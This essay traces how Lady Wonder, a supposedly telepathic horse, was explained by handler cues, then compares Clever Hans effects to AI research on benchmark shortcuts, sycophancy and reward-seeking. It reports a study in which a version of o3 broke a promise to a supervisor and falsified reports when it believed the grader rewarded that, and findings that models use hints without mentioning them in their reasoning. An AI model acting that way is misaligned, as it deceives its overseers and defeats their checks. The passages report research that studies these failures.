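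Animals can also switch between signals, as Pinchbeck's pig did when it began to follow his posture instead of his sniff. If a horse can follow either its owner's voice or her movements, it will still succeed when only one of them is removed. An experimenter who removes one signal at a time could therefore conclude that neither matters. The experimenter has to remove both at once, along with any other signals that nobody has noticed.

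The blind test that had exposed Hans would not have helped here, because a telepathic horse also needs somebody to know the answer. This is how a horse should do on a simple sum under each of the three explanations:

| Who knows the answer | If the horse can do sums | If it reads cues | If it is telepathic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone it can see or hear | Right | Right | Right |
| Nobody | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
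| Only someone it cannot see or hear | Right | Wrong | Right |

The Rhines could have told telepathy from cue-reading only by putting everyone who knew the answer out of Lady's sight and hearing. One of them could have sat in a closed building down the road with a number drawn at random, while someone who did not know the number recorded which block Lady touched. Accounts of their trials mention no such test.

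Gayle, like the Berlin commission, had left open the possibility of an undiscovered cue when he said he had no solution. The Rhines had no more right than he did to rule one out, and "an unknown process" explained no more than "I don't know" would have.

### The second visit

The Rhines returned in December 1928 and found that Lady now depended on signals from Fonda. In *Second Report on Lady, the "Mind-Reading" Horse*, published in the same journal in 1929, they concluded that she had lost her telepathic power. They deserve credit for publishing a result so awkward for their first paper. Psi Encyclopedia's *Animals in Psi Research* reports the high scores of the first test and the failure of the second, and says that Rhine had been careful to prevent unconscious signals such as slight movements of Fonda's whip.

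An obvious alternative is that Lady had followed signals all along and the Rhines missed them on their first visit. This requires only that careful people made a mistake, as others had with Hans. The Rhines' explanation requires that Lady was telepathic, lost the ability within a year, and could by then do much the same act by following signals.

The Rhines could reply that they had recognised the signals in December and so would have recognised them the winter before. But a signal is much easier to see once you know what it looks like, as Pfungst found with his own head movements.

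The only evidence that Lady had lost her ability was her failure in December. The suggestion was not absurd, since animals do lose abilities, through illness for example. But if she had done well, the Rhines would surely have taken this as confirmation of telepathy. When she did badly, they kept their belief in the first result and added the claim of a lost ability to protect it. By this reasoning, no result from the second visit could have counted against the first.

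Rhine looked for other telepathic animals and found none. In 1930 he turned to people, starting with children at summer camps, and asked them to guess the number on a card he was hiding. In 1940 LIFE reported that Lady had lost her special powers and that her owner was billing her merely as "The Educated Horse", but the magazine's expert on extrasensory perception still believed that she had once had them.

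### The magicians

In 1956 the American magician Milbourne Christopher visited the stable and introduced himself as John Banks. When he asked Lady for his name, she spelled BANKS, the false name he had given Fonda.

Christopher then tested whether Fonda was using *pencil reading*, a mentalist's technique for working out what someone is writing by watching the pencil move. He made the movements for a 9 but let the pencil touch the paper only on the downstroke, so that he wrote a 1. Lady answered 9. A horse that could perceive the paper, or read in Christopher's mind what he knew was on it, should have answered 1, but anyone watching the pencil would have thought he had written a 9.

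The trick alone does not rule out telepathy, because Fonda could have innocently misread the pencil and Lady could have read Fonda's mind. But Christopher also concluded that Fonda was guiding the horse with slight cues as it reached the right letter, and if she was, Lady did not need telepathy.

John Scarne, another magician, described the cues in detail in a passage that Waters quotes. He reported that Fonda stood about two and a half feet behind Lady, at an angle of roughly 60 degrees to her head, with a small whip in her right hand. A horse's eyes are on the sides of its head, so Lady could see the whip while she appeared to be looking at the blocks. When Fonda shook it once, Lady lowered her head to within a couple of inches of the blocks. At a second shake she began to move her head back and forth over the row, and at a third she touched the block beneath her nose. The first two shakes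 were the same for every answer, so only the timing of the third determined the letter, as the timing of the sniff had for the pig.

Defenders of Lady replied that she often answered correctly when Fonda did not know the answer or was not there. Scarne found that she was usually wrong when Fonda did not know the answer. Without a record of who else was present and what they knew, the defenders' cases are no better as evidence than the Rhines'.

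Both magicians published their findings decades after the Rhines' first visit, so their accounts are not direct evidence of what happened in the tent. Scarne's visit is hard to date, although he mentions blocks and not the lever device. Fonda could have changed her methods in the meantime, and if Rhine did keep the whip under control, it does not explain his results. Christopher's trick is more relevant to those results, because it suggests how Fonda could have learned an answer that an experimenter thought he had kept from her. If she could see Rhine's pencil as he wrote "Mesopotamia", she could have worked out the word from its first five letters, since few English words begin with MESOP.

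Duke University Libraries now describes Lady as very well trained and her handler as "the mastermind". This may be unfair to Fonda, who by all accounts always believed in the horse and may have signalled without knowing it, as von Osten did. But shaking a whip three times for every letter is harder to do by accident than moving one's head slightly. If Fonda cued Lady on purpose, the horse was closer to Pinchbeck's pig than to Hans, but the Rhines' reasoning was at fault either way.

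### "Pittsfield Water Wheel"

Cues cannot explain a correct prediction, because nobody present knows the answer yet. Lady could at most have spelled out Fonda's guess, so her reputation as a prophet depended on how people counted her correct predictions.

Lady's predictions are poorly documented. In one account she made her name by picking the winner of Jack Dempsey's 1927 fight with Jack Sharkey, and in another it was Dempsey's fight with Gene Tunney. Weird Historian credits her with foreseeing Harry Truman's surprise victory in the 1948 presidential election, but Fonda herself listed that as the one Lady got wrong. Lady also reportedly chose 28 winners out of 28 at a Baltimore racecourse, which is doubtful because the owner of such a horse probably wouldn't have needed to sell questions at three for a dollar. LIFE printed three of her college football picks in 1952, and one was right.

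Her most famous success came in the same year. Danny Matson, a four-year-old from Quincy, Massachusetts, had been missing for months when a friend of the district attorney went to Richmond on a hunch and asked Lady where he was. She spelled "Pittsfield Water Wheel". The police found no water wheel in Pittsfield, Massachusetts. A police captain then wondered whether she had meant the "Field and Wilde Water Pit", an abandoned quarry near the boy's home. The police had already searched the quarry, but they searched it again and found his body.

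The answer did send them back to the right place, and the two names are strikingly similar. But to make them match, the captain had to split "Pittsfield" in half, move "Pitts" to the end and drop two of its letters, and change "Wheel" to "Wilde". He did this after the plain reading had failed, and nobody had decided beforehand how close a match had to be. If the boy had drowned in a river or a mill pond, "Water Wheel" would have seemed at least as impressive.

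LIFE called the answer a "psychic misprint". In later retellings, the quarry's name is even closer to Lady's answer. Weird Historian gives it as "Pit Field Wilde Water", with the words in nearly the same order as hers.

Other customers were just as willing to read meaning into her answers. When a Massachusetts businessman asked where he could get a loan, Lady spelled "Heancock", and people took this to mean the insurance company John Hancock. When two children disappeared in Naperville, Illinois, she named the river near their home. The bodies turned up there, but searchers had already thought of the river.

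Lady's answer about Gary Hayman was too specific to rescue in this way. Gary, a nine-year-old who could not speak, had disappeared from his Rhode Island neighbourhood in 1952, leaving his clothes folded beside a stream. According to Waters, Fonda put questions from Gary's mother to Lady, who indicated that he was hurt but alive, in Kansas, with good people. His mother asked the Kansas State Police to look for him. In December 1953 hunters found a skull in the woods near his home, and a coroner identified it as Gary's.

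## The comparison with AI systems, 2019 to 2026

AI researchers who worry about overrating their systems use Clever Hans as a warning. The studies described below don't draw on the learned pigs or Lady Wonder. Some of these researchers want to know what an image classifier is responding to. Others doubt that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, measure the abilities they are supposed to. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) applies the comparison to software that diagnoses illness from recorded speech, where mistaking cue-reading for diagnostic ability could harm patients.

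Hans got his cues from the person asking the question. Much of the AI research that borrows his name concerns cues in the test material, which would be there no matter who asked. But language models can also respond to cues from the people who question them or the programs that grade them, which is closer to what Hans did.

### Cues in the test material

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a program that sorted photographs by what they showed. It was good at recognising horses. The researchers mapped which parts of each picture most influenced its decision, and in many of the horse pictures the most influential part was a photographer's tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried one. When the researchers removed the tag, the program no longer recognised the horse. When they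 pasted it onto a picture of a car, the program labelled the car a horse.

The tag was a *shortcut*, a feature of the data that occurs with the right answer but has nothing to do with the skill being tested. Nothing in the program's training distinguished the tag from a mane or a hoof. A blind test, in which the tester doesn't know the answer, would not have exposed the problem because the tag would still be in the picture, so the tester has to change the picture itself.

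Shortcuts can be hard to notice in medicine, where few people can judge the material by eye. *All I Hear is Noise* cites an experiment by Haynes and colleagues in which some models identified COVID-19 from chest X-rays just as well when the lungs were covered.

Language benchmarks contain shortcuts too. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, took 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as law, metaphor and moral judgement, and trained very simple statistical programs to predict the answers. These programs used only surface features, such as which words and pairs of words appeared in a question, so they could not have followed an argument. The researchers scored them with Cohen's kappa:

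κ = (share right − share expected from guessing) ÷ (1 − share expected from guessing)

Guessing scores 0 and getting every answer right scores 1. On a test with two equally common answers, a program that gets 80% right scores (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The simple programs scored above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks, and above 0.6 on some, including one about corporate lobbying.

This proves that shortcuts were available, but not that language models used them. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore compared how 44 language models did on the questions that the simple programs got right and on the questions that the programs got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the first group. Those questions may have been easier, though, and the researchers called their evidence inconclusive. To settle the matter, they would have needed to alter the words in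 the questions and see whether the models' answers changed, as Lapuschkin's team did with the tag.

De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Semantic Deception*, using cues that conflicted with the task. They gave models simple additions in which each digit and sign was replaced with a word or punctuation mark. In one example, 34,825 + 6,071 became a request to name the capital of France in one word. The prompt included the key to the code and told the model to do the sum. The right answer was therefore 40,896, but a model that followed the cue would answer "Paris". Other versions used meaningless strings of letters or unconnected words. Misleading wording could make performance significantly worse, even in *reasoning models*, which produce long intermediate text before they answer.

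Another approach is to change a detail that should not affect whether a model can solve the problem. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has, and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. The researchers used four pairs of small numbers and asked each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair and almost never with another. The models did well whatever the numbers when asked how many girls there were in total, which requires the same addition and has the same answer, so their trouble was not with arithmetic or with reading the question.

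One result suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained on the Alice problem. The model came out in June 2024, a month after the researchers published the problem. It solved the original and a version with Bob in place of Alice almost perfectly, but did badly on an unpublished version with both of them. To test whether earlier exposure could produce this pattern, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its score rose from near zero to near perfect on most versions of the original, but it still did poorly on the one with both Alice and Bob.

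High scores on difficult benchmarks did not guarantee high scores on the Alice problem either. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems but 59% on a version of the Alice problem about friends. A smaller model derived from it scored 94% and 0.3% on the same two tests.

All of these models are now old, so the results do not show that the leading models of late 2026 still fail. Two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini, already averaged above 70% on the harder versions, and their scores varied little when the numbers changed, although Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that the models had trained on similar problems. A good score on the published versions would prove little today, because they have been public for so long. Testing newer models for the weakness will require new variations. The experiment also leaves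 the cause uncertain. It shows that irrelevant numbers affected the answers, but unlike the test with the pasted tag, it does not identify a cue.

### Cues from the questioner

Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a language model changes its answer to suit the user. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) measures this by adding unsupported hints to multiple-choice questions and attributing them to a professor, a friend or a dog. Even the dog's opinion swayed some small models, one of which wrote in its reasoning that "the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is".

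Hans could not calculate at all, so he needed a cue for every answer. A language model usually has some ability of its own, and a hint only makes certain answers more likely. An experimenter can separate the model's ability from the hint's effect by asking the same questions with no hint, a correct hint and a wrong one. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) did this with two now-outdated models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 79% and 92% of a set of mathematics problems without hints. Correct hints helped most on difficult problems. Wrong hints did little harm in advanced mathematics but more on problems of medium difficulty.

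The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so a user who finds no mention of the hint there can't conclude that it had no effect. Similarly, the Berlin commission couldn't rule out a signal just because it had seen none.

In some ways, though, a language model is much easier to test than a horse. Pfungst had to look for a tiny movement the questioner did not know he was making. When a user types a question to a model, every cue is in the text, and an experimenter can send the same text a thousand times with one word changed. Horses and human volunteers also get used to an experiment, whereas a model starts each conversation without having learned from the last one, unless someone has given it a memory.

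Training can also teach a model to aim for a high score from a grader. In *reinforcement learning*, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what the grader is checking for. But a model that has learned to do whatever it expects the grader to reward will behave identically, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Similarly, nobody could have told whether Pinchbeck's pig was following his sniff or his posture while he gave both.

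Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two possibilities. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one style of programming and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy uses the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

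The researchers needed the grader's taste to conflict with the users' because a model told only about the grader's taste might treat it as the users' taste too, and adopt the style to be helpful. They instilled the false beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may treat the situation as a test and choose whatever the tester seems to want.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also describes a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run:

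| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended far more on the grader's apparent preferences. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

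These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they are not the model OpenAI released. On programming style, the models shifted clearly towards the grader during training in two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed in the other two. The researchers also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but in three of four tests it pointed slightly more to the grader for the model trained to please users.

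Like Pfungst's trials with deliberately mistimed movements, the experiment put the cue in conflict with the task and recorded which one the performer followed. But Hans was responding to a movement he could see at that moment, whereas o3 was acting on a belief, acquired in training, about a grader. Sending the questioner out of the room would not change that belief. The promise test also has no right answer that a questioner could give away, so the blind test does not apply.

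### Answers that nobody had

The blind test still works for questions that have a right answer, but it has to go further than it did in Berlin. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, which may include the published answer. Hiding the answer from the questioner is therefore not enough, and the safest question is one that nobody has yet answered.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes such a case. ECDSA is a widely used method of signing digital messages. The US standards agency NIST adopted it in 2000, along with a list of mathematical curves to use with it. Each curve came with a *seed*, a long number that anyone could use to recalculate part of the curve's definition. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to hide a weakness.

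The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds from a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023, and the colleague who had written the code did not remember the details. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find the source.

In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence (Faridi, *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, 2026). In under half an hour, the model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, and that there was no sentence.

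Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains that the generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, for which the NSA's program used the current time in seconds. The program took the output 20 bytes at a time and rejected any batch that did not give a valid curve. When the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd batch is the published seed for the curve P-256. Valsorda checked the method by writing his own version of the program, and his printout shows ten published seeds coming from six starting times.

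Luck could not have produced this match. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. The latest batch to match a seed in Valsorda's printout was the 7,026th, so a generous count of the candidates is

63,072,000 × 7,026 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹¹.

Twenty bytes can take 256²⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ different values. Ten seeds matched candidates. If the theory were wrong, the chance of any candidate matching a particular seed would be about 3 in 10³⁷.

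The questioner could not have cued the model with the answer, because he did not know it. The only expectation the model could have picked up from experts, that there was a joke sentence, was wrong. The bounty had gone unclaimed for three years, which suggests that nobody had written the answer down. If so, the model could not have remembered it from its training.

A questioner can still help without knowing the answer. Valsorda credits ten people at Anthropic with solving the riddle. If one of them suggested trying the clock, that would have helped a great deal, and the model would deserve less of the credit. But the suggestion would have been an idea about the problem, not a cue from someone who already knew the answer. The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good reason why the others are missing, but this does not weaken the match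 for the published seeds.

A cue might also get in more subtly. Hans only had to keep tapping until somebody's head moved, and a model can similarly keep guessing until a program accepts its answer. Guessing would soon answer a four-choice question without any skill, but it would not work with 10⁴⁸ possible values, because a machine trying a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10²² years to go through them all. The model had to find a rule that narrowed the search, and finding it was the hard part of the problem.

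Open problems in mathematics provide the same kind of evidence. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, reports this result and describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which relies on the proof-checking program Lean. Lean can reject a step that does not follow, but it contains no finished proof for the model to copy. A model that keeps trying until Lean accepts its work must still produce a valid proof, however it arrives at it.

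### What right answers leave open

Solving one hard problem does not show that a model is equally good at others. The teachers who put Hans at the level of a child of 13 or 14 inferred a general education from a few kinds of answer. That inference works fairly well for schoolchildren, because a child who can add fractions can usually do easier things too. It can fail badly for a language model, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, which gave correct answers in competition mathematics but failed on the Alice problem. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the correct answers because of those failures.

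Right answers also don't settle whether a model reasons or understands. Reasoning models produce a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that looks like a record of how they reached the answer. Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that cast doubt on whether it is one. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct intermediate text with wrong or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace readable steps. A study of openly available models found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer.

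Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the models do "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. On this view, the intermediate text helps a model produce something like the worked solutions it was trained on, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that the technique improves accuracy, but warns that the text may not reflect what happens inside the model. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants systems that can apply a procedure reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

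Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of this criticism. He calls an earlier Apple paper, which reported that reasoning models collapsed on surprisingly simple puzzles, "wrong". He attributes its results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He also thinks it is more productive to ask what the models can do than to explain away their successes. He believes the unit distance model was reasoning as a human would, but outsiders cannot check this against the model's original chain of thought because OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary.

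The experiments are good evidence that a model's written steps can be a poor guide to how it gets its answers. They are much weaker evidence that the model does not reason, because it could be reasoning in a way that the text does not record. Bubeck's examples show that the models can solve problems nobody had solved before, which is hard to explain as retrieval unless retrieval includes combining old ideas in new ways. The clock theory may have come about this way, since starting a random number generator from the time was an old programming habit. A human cryptographer who solved the riddle by remembering that habit would get credit for good reasoning.

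The dispute matters more in practice when nobody can check the answer. Mitchell compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful even though nobody knows quite how it works. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust the models where checking is harder. Valsorda could run the generator himself and compare the seeds, but a supervisor who has only a model's promise has nothing to compare it with. Whether the late version of o3 kept such a promise depended largely on what it predicted the grader would reward.
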